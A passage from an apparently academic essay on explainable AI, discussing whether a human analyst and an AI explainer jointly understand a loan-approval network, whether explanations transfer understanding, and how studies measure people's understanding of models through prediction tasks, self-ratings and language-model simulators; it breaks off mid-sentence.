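Koskinen considers three responses. One is to treat the AI as something that scientists merely rely on, either by focusing on its reliability or by adopting a less demanding notion of trust that a machine can meet. She objects that work taking this approach typically disregards the arguments that collaborators need the more demanding kind. In the loan office, the analyst can test many of the explainer's predictions. But Koskinen also cites Torsten Wilholt's point that collaborators must trust one another's value judgements, including how to trade off different risks. An explainer that reports every faint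 sign of a penalty for moving house will raise false alarms, and one that reports only clear signs will miss real penalties. A colleague could answer for choosing one policy over the other, but the explainer can't, and the analyst may not know that there was a choice.

Another response is to accept that the AI already works as an epistemic quasi-agent. This describes a long question-and-answer session with an AI quite well, but it gives a colleague's role to something that can't take responsibility. The other participants can therefore only rely on the AI, and they have to do so blindly.

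The last response comes closest to a joint system. The human and the AI form an extended agent, and the human takes responsibility for how the whole works. This gives the regulator somebody to trust, but the AI part remains opaque to the person responsible for it. If the analyst certifies that the network doesn't penalise people for moving to take a first job, the regulator will assume that she followed the evidence to that conclusion, when she followed only some of it and couldn't see how the explainer handled the rest.

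This problem is about trust, so it doesn't directly refute the claim that the pair understands. A dishonest engineer can understand a network and still not deserve trust, and an editor can be accountable for a newspaper that contains articles she doesn't understand. The pair could in principle understand the loan network without being a trustworthy source of information about it. Koskinen also says only that there is *currently* no satisfactory account, which leaves room for new ways of checking and documenting what explainers do.

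### Can a language model be a member of a group that understands?

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, addresses the question most directly and answers no. DuVall uses Kenneth Boyd's distinction between two accounts of group understanding. On the *deflationary* account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the *inflationary* account, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand.

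DuVall tests language models against theories of understanding by Alison Hills, Kareem Khalifa and Soazig Le Bihan, and concludes that the models fail all three. A deflationist, who holds that a group understands only if most of its members do, must then deny that the analyst and the explainer understand the network as a pair. Most of a group of two means both members, so the analyst's own understanding isn't enough, however good it is. This isn't much of a loss for supporters of the joint system, because deflationary understanding reduces to the members' understanding anyway.

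The thesis also discusses the story of Max Planck's chauffeur, which is probably apocryphal. The chauffeur has heard Planck's lecture so often that he delivers it himself, while Planck sits in the audience wearing the chauffeur's cap. When a professor asks a difficult question, the chauffeur says it is so easy that his driver can answer it. Together the two could get through any lecture and any questions, yet nobody would credit the understanding to the pair, because it is all Planck's. An analyst who reads out the explainer's rule and passes on every follow-up question is in the chauffeur's position, though it is less certain that the explainer has the kind of understanding Planck had.

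The inflationary account leaves more room for joint understanding, since the explainer could contribute without understanding anything itself. But DuVall argues that members of a group that grasps something together must recognise that they depend on one another, and that language models can't do this. The analyst knows that she needs the explainer to find out what is inside the network, but on DuVall's view the explainer isn't aware that it needs her to find out what the clerks do. DuVall concludes that the explainer can only be a powerful tool that supports her individual understanding.

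Some requirement of this kind seems reasonable, since two strangers who each own half of a map don't jointly know the route. It is less clear that language models fail it. The teaching explainer that Kim and colleagues propose would keep track of what the user knows, and it might ask the analyst about the blank boxes before committing to an answer. Something that recognised its dependence would behave this way. DuVall needs a reason to think this behaviour isn't enough, and a defender of the epistemic stance would probably reject any such reason.

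The argument also concerns *members* of groups, whereas some parts of Chen and colleagues' distributed systems can be mere resources, which recognise nothing. So even if DuVall is right that the explainer can't be the analyst's partner, it could still be part of a larger system that understands, provided that the system doesn't reduce to the analyst.

### When the pair breaks up

If the analyst's own understanding extended to include the explainer, then on the morning it is offline she has either lost part of that understanding or, because the outage is short, kept it. If the pair understood the model together, she has lost no understanding, because she never had any herself. In that case, a colleague who asks her about the applicant who moved in June is asking one member for an answer that only the pair can give, like asking a single judge for the court's ruling.

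The joint system might still exist while the explainer is unavailable, though, just as a court still exists at weekends. On Delarivière's approach, this presumably depends on whether the pattern resumes. If the explainer comes back on Thursday and the Desk answers as it did before, the manager has good reason to treat it as the same subject. The subject might even survive an upgrade to the explainer or the arrival of a new analyst, as a court survives a change of judges. But if the supplier withdraws the explainer for good, the subject and its understanding no longer exist, even though the analyst is still there.

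Patton's and DuVall's views have less dramatic consequences. On these views, the analyst has lost a tool, so she can't use the explainer to settle new questions. She still accepts the 25 per cent limit, and if she remembers the ten forms she tested, she still has her reasons for accepting it. She keeps whatever understanding she had as an individual, and there was no group understanding to lose.

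On any of these views, the person remains responsible after the pair no longer exists. If the analyst signed a report on the loan network, the regulator may ask her about it a year later, when the version of the explainer she used no longer runs. She will have to answer for the report's findings, and she may be unable to reconstruct them.

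## Can an explanation pass understanding to the person who receives it?

The analyst could still answer the regulator a year later if she had come to understand the network herself while the explainer was running. Her understanding would then have come from an explanation. Philosophers agree that people often gain knowledge just by being told things, but many doubt that people can gain understanding this way.

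*Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* (Malfatti, 2021) describes a theatregoer watching *Othello* from behind a pillar, half asleep. Her neighbour whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. She now knows this, although her only reason for believing it is that her neighbour said so.

Hearing an explanation doesn't seem to be enough for understanding, because the listener also has to grasp how the facts connect. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez borrows an example from Henk de Regt: a student who correctly says that an increase in carbon dioxide causes global warming doesn't understand the warming until she has some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

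Linda Zagzebski concludes that a teacher can only "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student understands. Pritchard similarly treats understanding as the achievement of the person who understands. Malfatti rejects this view but illustrates it with a comparison to sport. On this view, understanding is like a winning shot by Roger Federer in a grand slam final. He owes a great deal to his team, but the credit for the shot is his alone. Knowledge is more like a football goal that depends on a brilliant pass.

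### What Watson can leave to Holmes

Malfatti argues that people depend on one another for understanding in all the ways they do for knowledge. Sometimes the other person only triggers the understanding and deserves no credit for it. According to legend, for example, Werner Heisenberg had a crucial idea about electrons while watching a man disappear and reappear between streetlamps in a Copenhagen park.

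Malfatti says that someone understands an event through an account of it when the event fits with the rest of what she believes, she understands the account, the account is at least as good as any available alternative, and most of what she believes because of it is roughly true. A guide can help her meet each of these conditions. For example, a woman reads that giant locusts have invaded northern Italy and is puzzled, because she associates locusts with the equator. A friend reminds her that the climate is warming and points out that the Po valley is drying up and that species are moving north. If she suspects pesticide companies of releasing the locusts, the friend can explain that the plot would make no sense, because farmers would avoid pesticides, which poison the soil.

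In Malfatti's boldest case, Sherlock Holmes concludes that an escaped orangutan climbed through a window, strangled a woman and hid her body in the chimney. Watson follows the theory, which explains everything at the scene. He hasn't compared it with other explanations and couldn't say why Holmes rejected them, but he trusts Holmes's judgment. Malfatti thinks Watson understands the death and that the credit belongs overwhelmingly to Holmes.

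Malfatti grants that Watson has to understand the theory himself, which is much of what Zagzebski wanted. They still disagree about credit, but both accept that the receiver must do some of the grasping. On Malfatti's account, the analyst can rely on the explainer to find the rule and compare it with rival rules, but must see for herself how the two limits lead to a particular verdict.

Some philosophers would object that a person who can't weigh the alternatives doesn't understand. Malfatti replies that understanding comes in degrees. That is fair, but once Holmes has left, Watson can still explain how the animal got in and yet can't say why it couldn't have been a burglar. Likewise, the analyst could still apply her two limits a year later but be unable to tell the regulator why the explainer identified house moves as the cause rather than job changes, which often happen at the same time.

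Watson also has excellent reasons to trust Holmes, who is nearly always right. Explainers that invent details haven't earned that trust. And Holmes understands the case, whereas the explainer may not understand anything, though this last difference may matter less. Malfatti discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing it. Her pupils come to know things she doesn't. If understanding works the same way, an explainer that doesn't understand the network could still help the analyst understand it, provided its account was accurate.

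### Explanations that are not strictly true

Researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation of a network has to be. Many methods in explainable AI (XAI) build a *surrogate*, a simpler model $M$ that imitates the network $f$. The aim is that $M(x) \approx f(x)$ for each input $x$. The analyst's two limits are a surrogate for the loan network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, points out that surrogates must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. Other critics say that surrogates offer only "ersatz understanding", which leaves people with the false impression that they understand the network better.

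Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers that a false model can still help people understand, as models of frictionless planes do. His first example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ using a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another.

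His other example departs further from the truth. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed. Biologists use a model in which returning favours is advantageous in the long run to explain how this habit could evolve. The model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which would otherwise hide the advantage of returning favours.

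Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisations like these. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can show that some factors make no important difference by giving them an obviously false value, such as zero. They also let people focus on one pattern by setting others aside. He finds the same benefits in LIME, a popular XAI method that makes small changes to one input, measures how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. The equation shows which features of that input mattered most.

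Suppose the loan network rejects a woman whose debt payments take 42 per cent of her income and who last moved house ten years ago. LIME would show that her debts mattered and her moving date didn't, because slightly lower debts would have got her accepted and a slightly different moving date would have changed nothing. Fleisher defends this focus on small changes on the grounds that people are more likely to make them. But if she sells her house, pays off part of her mortgage and moves somewhere smaller, her payments fall to 30 per cent of her income and the network still rejects her, because she has just moved.

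Whether LIME's omission helps or misleads depends on what the user knows about it. Physicists know roughly where the gas law fails, and a competent user recognises its falsehoods as false. An analyst who knows that LIME considers only small changes can treat its zeros the same way. She can't do this with an explainer's invented details, because nothing marks them as false. Fleisher's defence therefore works for deliberate simplifications but not for the invented details in current explainers' output.

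Fleisher claims only that surrogates *can* provide understanding. He acknowledges that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, may disagree about which features mattered most. He wants researchers to judge surrogates by the standards they apply to scientific models, such as predictive power. He is stricter about the reasons a lender gives to applicants. If the lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, her low income must have driven the decision. An explanation could therefore be good enough for the analyst to use but not good enough to send to an applicant.

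### Success in using the system

Páez argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, that nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network's output, and that the field should therefore aim for understanding instead. Following Catherine Elgin, he says that a surrogate model need only be "true enough".

Páez argues that a full list of a network's weights wouldn't show a person how the inputs lead to the output, because the effect of each input depends on the values of all the others. This is a better argument than his claim that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. That claim looks like a mistake, since anyone who has the file can read the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the premise that researchers know every weight exactly and still don't understand the network.

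Páez gives an ability-based account of understanding, which measures it by what a person can successfully do with a system. Signs of understanding include answering what-if questions correctly and fixing the system, improving it, profiting from it or gaming it. There is no single benchmark, because different users need to do different things. In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, he complains that many researchers build explanatory models for themselves rather than for the intended users, such as doctors and parole officers.

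Páez thinks surrogates give people more understanding than statements about single cases, such as "With debts at 39 per cent, you would have been accepted." This kind of statement shows how to change the verdict but not why it changes. However, the evidence he cites is mixed. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who received only these statements did no better than people who received no explanation. People who received rules became better at identifying the decisive factor in a case but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations, so the rules only partly met Páez's own standard.

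Páez also counts correct use of a surrogate as evidence that someone understands the network it approximates. This seems too generous, because people can follow a surrogate by rote, as they can long division. To rule this out, the test would have to include tasks the surrogate doesn't cover.

### Skills that nobody can hand over

Stuart argues that practical understanding requires skills for which a person is responsible, so telling someone something isn't enough to give them that understanding. When a layperson and a radiologist look at the same x-ray, only the radiologist sees a tumour. The radiologist could teach the layperson to see it, but the layperson would have to practise. Stuart suggests that grasping an explanation is also a skill. If so, the analyst needs practice even to understand why the network rejected someone.

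Suppose the explainer had told the analyst simply that the network rejects people whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income. Fleisher could accept this as an idealisation if the analyst knew that it left something out and wanted only the main pattern. Páez would ask what the analyst needed it for. It might be enough for a branch manager who makes rough guesses, but the analyst has to find out when the network rejects people, and she would be wrong about every recent mover whose payments were between 25 and 40 per cent of their income.

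Stuart would look at what she did with the account. She would gain little skill by keeping it on a card and reading from it. If she instead spent a week using it to guess the network's verdicts, noticed that the account fails for some people, and learned to recognise them, she would have some understanding, even if she could never state the second limit. She could even be wrong about why her guesses worked. Stuart allows that early chemists had practical understanding of combustion while believing in phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

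Páez and Stuart disagree most clearly about two analysts who perform equally well, one after weeks of practice and the other by using a rule she was given. The two score the same on Páez's measure, but the one who practised scores higher on Stuart's. The practised analyst might also cope better if the lender retrained the network, and then their scores on Páez's measure could differ too. But if the two performed equally well in every situation, Stuart's extra requirement would seem to be about who deserves praise rather than who understands.

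Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that matches a network's outputs from one that also matches the steps the network takes to produce them. They say that researchers who study a network's mechanisms should aim for the second kind, which none of these three accounts requires. The analyst's two limits could predict nearly every verdict even if nothing inside the network corresponded to "moved within the past year".

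### When there is no word for it

The network might instead be tracking the unnamed mixture of address changes, job changes and form-filling habits from the earlier example. The analyst knows no word for this mixture, so the explainer must either use the nearest English phrase, which is slightly wrong, or give a long definition that she can't hold in mind.

In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect this problem to be common because people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a proof of concept, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

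People already had the ideas of length and variety, so these examples show people teaching a machine. The analyst has the harder task of learning from the machine. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarises this line of research, suggests making up words for the concepts researchers are trying to understand in a model, then using the model's command of language to explore them.

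Suppose the explainer calls the mixture "flitting". The word alone wouldn't tell the analyst which applicants flit, but she might learn to recognise them by sorting hundreds of forms and checking her answers, much as radiologists learn to see tumours and chess grandmasters have learned ideas from a chess program. Learning this way takes longer than reading a sentence, and the explainer's job becomes choosing good examples and correcting the analyst's mistakes.

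### Could people understand everything a network does?

Some concepts might be impossible to teach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ for the set a human understands. The machine's concepts that the human lacks are then $C_M \setminus C_H$. With effort and good explanations, she may be able to learn some of them. Those that remain incomprehensible to humans are *alien concepts*, $C_A$, where

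$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H.$$

If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability can achieve little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

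They offer no arguments that either form of the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class. Without a definition, the principle is hard to test, because a supporter could say that any network nobody managed to understand was outside the class. They do offer an analogy: a universal computer can imitate any other computer given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But a computer imitates another by following steps, and the person in Searle's Chinese Room follows steps without understanding Chinese. The analogy supports the claim that a patient person with enough paper could work out any network's output by hand, but it gives less support to the claim that she would understand why the network produced it.

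The strong form says that people could understand such an intelligence given enough time *and* concise explanations, memory devices and cognitive tools. If someone uses these tools to learn and then puts them away, the understanding is clearly her own. But if she needs them every time, it is unclear who or what understands. Barbara always needs her sheet of paper, but she still chooses the equations and connects them herself. If the tools include an explainer that makes the connections for people, the principle could hold without anyone learning an alien concept. "Humans can understand this network" might then mean only that humans can have a machine that answers questions about it.

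### Reliable answers and people's own reasons

A machine like that could also make its owner less inclined to work things out. Hila (2024) argues this in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* by distinguishing two ways a belief can be justified. A belief has *reliable* justification if it comes from a source that is usually right, and *reflective* justification if the person can give and assess the reasons for it. For example, a commuter has reliable justification for believing that a bridge will hold, while an engineer who can explain the standards behind its design has reflective justification.

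Nobody can check everything, so Hila thinks a society needs both kinds. People have a duty to know the reasons within their own field, but on other subjects they may rely on others as long as they monitor how good their sources are.

Hila argues that language models offer only reliable justification. They pass on conclusions that people have reasoned through, without access to the reasons. If their answers are usually right, people have less incentive to learn the reasons themselves. People become worse at catching the models' errors and contribute less well-reasoned material for training future models. In Hila's view, making the models explainable would help people evaluate them but wouldn't remove this danger.

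AI systems now produce results that nobody had worked out before, so the claim that models only pass on human reasoning is out of date. It never described explainers well. Nobody knew the loan network's limits before the explainer found them, so it can't have passed on anyone's reasoning about those limits or weakened anyone's understanding of them. The analyst could, however, lose practice in investigating a network, which involves reading old decisions, forming a guess and choosing forms to test it.

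The argument about incentives doesn't need the outdated premise, and it implies that better explainers could make the problem worse. An analyst who keeps finding invented details has a reason to check every answer, but if the explainer were right 99 times out of 100, checking would feel like a waste of time. This is plausible, but Hila doesn't measure how much understanding people lose, or how quickly. Hila also accepts that people might adjust. If reliable knowledge stopped growing because everyone relied on machines to reason for them, people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves.

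An explanation also differs from a bare answer in that it can contain the reasons. If the analyst works through why an applicant with debts at 30 per cent was rejected, and tests the reason on a few new forms, she gains some of the reflective justification that Hila wants her to have. If she only copies the explanation into her report, her sole justification is that the explainer is reliable. The commuter can reasonably rely on the engineer in this way, but understanding the network is the analyst's job, and the applicants, her manager and the regulator all rely on her to do it.

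## How is a person's understanding of a model measured?

Researchers infer how well a person understands an AI model from how well they do tasks involving it. Kim and colleagues think people's mental models can't be evaluated directly. Participants may have to predict the AI model's outputs, predict how an output changes when someone edits the input, find and repair the model's errors, or explain the model in their own words.

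The result also depends on whether the explanation stays on the screen during the test. The test measures what the person can do with the explanation if it is still visible, and what they can do unaided if it has been removed.

### Predicting outputs on new inputs

Simulatability tests ask people to predict a model's output for a new input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim named this task "forward simulation" in 2017, and *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes it as the most common way to test explanations on people. Participants must predict what the model will do even when the model is wrong, so if the loan network will reject a good borrower, the correct answer is "reject".

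Barez and colleagues define the *explanation utility* as the difference an explanation makes to the chance of a correct prediction:

$$\text{Utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

Suppose the manager gives the analyst 100 new forms, and the explainer's account is right about all of them. She has already worked out the 40 per cent limit from the old decisions, but not the stricter limit for recent movers.

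| Debt payments as share of income | Moved in past year? | Forms | Network's verdict | Her prediction without the explanation | Her prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Either | 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 25% to 40% | No | 20 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 25% to 40% | Yes | 10 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Over 40% | Either | 20 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

She gets 90 forms right without the explanation and 100 with it, so the utility is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. The utility would have been 1 if the manager had tested her only on the ten recent movers in the third row, and 0 if he had left them out. The analyst and the explanation are the same in all three cases, so a utility figure means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose the inputs.

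"With explanation" is also ambiguous, because the analyst may have the explanation in front of her or may have read it earlier. While the two limits are on the screen, she only has to apply them to each form. If she read them yesterday and has forgotten the one about house moves, she again gets 90 forms right, so the utility is 0.

Researchers have tested people both with and without explanations in front of them. In *InterroLang* (2023), six participants, including four of the paper's authors, saw a new input with explanations of the model's prediction for it and guessed the prediction. In the forward test that Hase and Bansal (2020) describe in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people saw explanations only while they were learning about the model, then made predictions unaided. The score was the change from an earlier round of predictions that people made before they had seen any explanations.

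Unaided people often do badly. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) could edit example texts during training and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. On new texts, they predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and access to explanations didn't help. This was true even for linear models, which add up a score for each word and which researchers usually consider easy to interpret. But *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which two kinds of explanation improved people's objective understanding. The survey also reports that results depend on the task.

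### Memorised answers and leaked labels

A participant can predict correctly without understanding the model if she remembers the answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 test forms come from the archive and the analyst remembers their verdicts. If she would be right on 70 per cent of the other 60 without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, her overall scores are 82 and 88 per cent.

Both scores are too high, but the utility is too low, at 0.06 instead of 0.10. In general, if she remembers a share $m$ of the answers, and her accuracy on the rest is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the measured utility is

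$$(1-m)(a_1 - a_0).$$

Memorised answers make an explanation look more helpful than it is only if people learned those answers from the explanation, for instance because the explainer used some of the test forms as examples.

An explanation can also leak the label, which means it gives away the output that the participant has to predict. If the screen shows the explanation "Her recent house move put her over the limit", anyone can tell that the network rejected the applicant, without knowing what the limit is. A participant who would have got 70 per cent right by guessing now gets everything right, and the utility is 0.30 although she has learned nothing about the network. Tests like the one in *InterroLang* are especially vulnerable to leaked labels because they show an explanation of the test input itself. The analyst's two limits are safer, because she still has to apply them to the form.

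### Predicting the effect of an edit

In a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, the participant knows the model's output for a given input. The tester changes something in that input and asks what the model will do now. This comes closer to testing grasping, because the participant has to answer a what-if question.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a test of this kind to 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question that altered the original. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with the robot's explanation of its original answer. The explanation was on the screen in the second round, so that round measured how well people could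 predict while looking at it.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement but warn that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They could also mislead participants. One participant read that being a mail carrier was less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous.

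The choice of edits matters as much as the choice of forms did for the analyst. When the edit only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were right 82 per cent of the time before they saw any explanation, and many could succeed by assuming that the robot would give the same answer again. They were right only 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, when the follow-up contradicted an assumption behind the original question.

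A fair test of the analyst would mix edits that change the verdict with edits that don't. For example, waiting a year after a house move helps an applicant with debts at 30 per cent but not one with debts at 45 per cent, so an analyst who always predicts "no change" will be wrong about the first applicant.

### Finding and repairing errors

Understanding a model should also help people fix its mistakes. Barez and colleagues suggest showing people a model's mistakes and asking them to identify the cause, or to propose a repair, which is then tested. The corresponding measure, *debugging utility*, is the chance that people fix an error with an explanation minus the chance that they fix it without one.

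The analyst might get a list of settled applicants whom the network wrongly held to the stricter limit. To find the cause of the errors, she has to trace them to the moving dates that clerks left blank. To fix them, she could ask the engineers to fill in the missing dates and retrain the network, then check whether the verdicts change.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data. Some had a dashboard about the data, some had one about the model's rules and the importance of each input, and some had both. The people with both produced the most accurate retrained models. Participants used the dashboards while they worked, so the experiment didn't measure what they could have repaired without them.

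Such a test also measures the retrained model directly and the person only indirectly. Someone who tries changes at random and keeps the best one can improve a model without learning why the change worked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this kind of test may measure only model improvement. Asking the person to identify the cause before allowing any repairs would help distinguish understanding from a lucky repair.

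### Explaining in one's own words

The manager could ask the analyst to write down how the network decides. This mostly tests whether she can paraphrase if the explainer's account is on the screen. Without the account, she has to rely on what she remembers and can work out.

Someone then has to grade her answer, but there may be no correct account of a neural network to grade it against. If the grader uses the explainer's account, the analyst gets full marks for repeating it, including any errors. She can also lose marks unfairly. On Stuart's view, a person can have practical understanding without being able to put it into words, so an analyst who predicts verdicts well might still write a poor explanation.

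Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way. They measure this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two analysts agree about 90 per cent of cases, and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.8. High agreement doesn't make them right, though. If both misread "moved house" as "changed job", kappa could be 1.

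### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility* (how coherent and understandable it seems) from its *utility* (how well it helps people achieve a goal) and its *faithfulness* (how closely it matches the way the model decides). People's ratings of their own understanding may reflect little more than plausibility.

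The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that such ratings can be unreliable. After trying to explain how everyday devices and natural phenomena work, people lowered their estimates of how well they understood them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that people usually notice when they can't name a capital, but find it hard to tell what a complete explanation would contain.

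Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in a case much like the analyst's. Their model predicted a borrower's risk of default from seven facts about the loan and the borrower. It was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, so it was hard to follow even though it wasn't a neural network. Participants saw a table of loan requests in which colours showed how far each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

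The online participants rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 after studying the predictions alone, and 4.75 after exploring the coloured table. Writing a 50-to-100-word explanation of the model and then answering eight prediction questions hardly changed their ratings. They answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly. Six questions had five options and two had three, so random guessing would have produced $6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.87$ correct answers. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanations.

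The supervised participants noticed the problem sooner. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had written their explanations. They also spent longer writing, about eleven minutes against seven, so explaining something in one's own words may expose the illusion only in people who make an effort. Everyone in the study had explored the coloured table before answering the prediction questions, so we can't tell from the results how useful the explanations were. People who had never seen the table might have done just as badly, or worse.

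Explanations that seem easy to understand may be particularly risky. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that such explanations communicated their explicit content well, but people also drew more false conclusions from what the explanations left out. The analyst's two limits are easy to understand and don't mention job changes, so she might conclude that job changes make no difference, although the explainer may never have examined them.

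People can also underrate their understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports a case in which explanations that revealed a model's inner workings improved people's performance without making them feel they understood much more. So a tester can't correct self-ratings just by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

AI-written explanations raise the same problem. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that researchers use to explain models, such as a ranking of the factors behind a credit-risk score. Each person saw seven charts, once without any explanation and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the models' predictions rose by 0.26 points.

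Participants never had to predict anything, so nobody knows whether they understood the models better. The study also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the original research. In one case, it wrote that a heatmap had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a good reason to trust the heatmap, but it doesn't explain how the model finds faults, so it could raise readers' trust without improving their understanding.

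Hong and Roth measured confidence and accuracy in the same people. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. These figures suggest that the 0.35-point gain is not good evidence that people could predict the models any better.

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools could lead scientists, too, to believe they understand the world better than they do. They argued that scientists might also think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They described these risks but did not measure them. The analyst faces a version of both risks, since she might mistake the parts of the network that her explainer can describe for the whole network.

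### Language models as test subjects

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the participants with a language model, called a *simulator*, that reads the explanation and predicts the target network's outputs. Zhong and colleagues did this in their experiment with loan-like forms.

Lek and colleagues use a language model as a judge of activation explanations and include a useful control. The judge has to answer a question about an activation from the explanation alone. It then has to answer the same question from an explanation of a closely related text for which the correct answer is different. If $y$ is the correct answer, $z$ the matching explanation and $z'$ the other one, the score is

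$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}.$$

If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the matching explanation and 0.2 with the other explanation, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. An explanation that gave only the general topic would score about 0, because both texts share the topic.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without such controls, a simulator can do well while making little use of the explanations. The target networks were text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Every simulator received a description of the task, and in some conditions it also received examples of the classifier's predictions, along with concepts the classifier had learned, scores for the importance of each word, or written reasons. It then predicted the classifier's outputs on new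 texts, with no explanations of those texts.

The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 0.7. Even if such a simulator matched the classifier on every text that the classifier got right, it would need to share a fraction $e$ of the classifier's errors, where

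$$0.5 + 0.5e = 0.7, \quad \text{so} \quad e = 0.4.$$

It shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of the classifier's predictions. Presumably some texts mislead most readers in the same way.

Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four simulators and reversed the pattern for the fourth. The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. One method's concept for dentists contained words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another's contained words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to an average score of 0.712 on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

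Earlier researchers tried to force simulators to use the explanations by giving the classes meaningless names such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this approach with a dummy explanation that only linked "Class_0" to "surgeon". The dummy beat every real explanation method because it revealed the labels, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators probably rely mainly on solving the task themselves, though they don't claim that simulators ignore the explanations entirely. Explanations helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder. They recommend that testers include more of the classifier's errors, add a dummy explanation that leaks the labels, and use several simulators.

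This study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people also bypass explanations. People might, since the analyst could predict many verdicts from her knowledge of lending. But a person who knows less than a language model may need the explanation more. An explanation that improves a simulator's predictions only slightly may therefore still help people, and people may not understand one that earns the simulator a high score.

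Hong and Roth gave their test to both people and language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The difference may be partly because the language models could decline to guess. On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as they did about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

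Kenny and colleagues make a more modest claim for simulators, which is that they may rank explanations in the same order as people do even if their scores are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ the amounts by which the simulator's averages differ from them. The simulator preserves the order whenever

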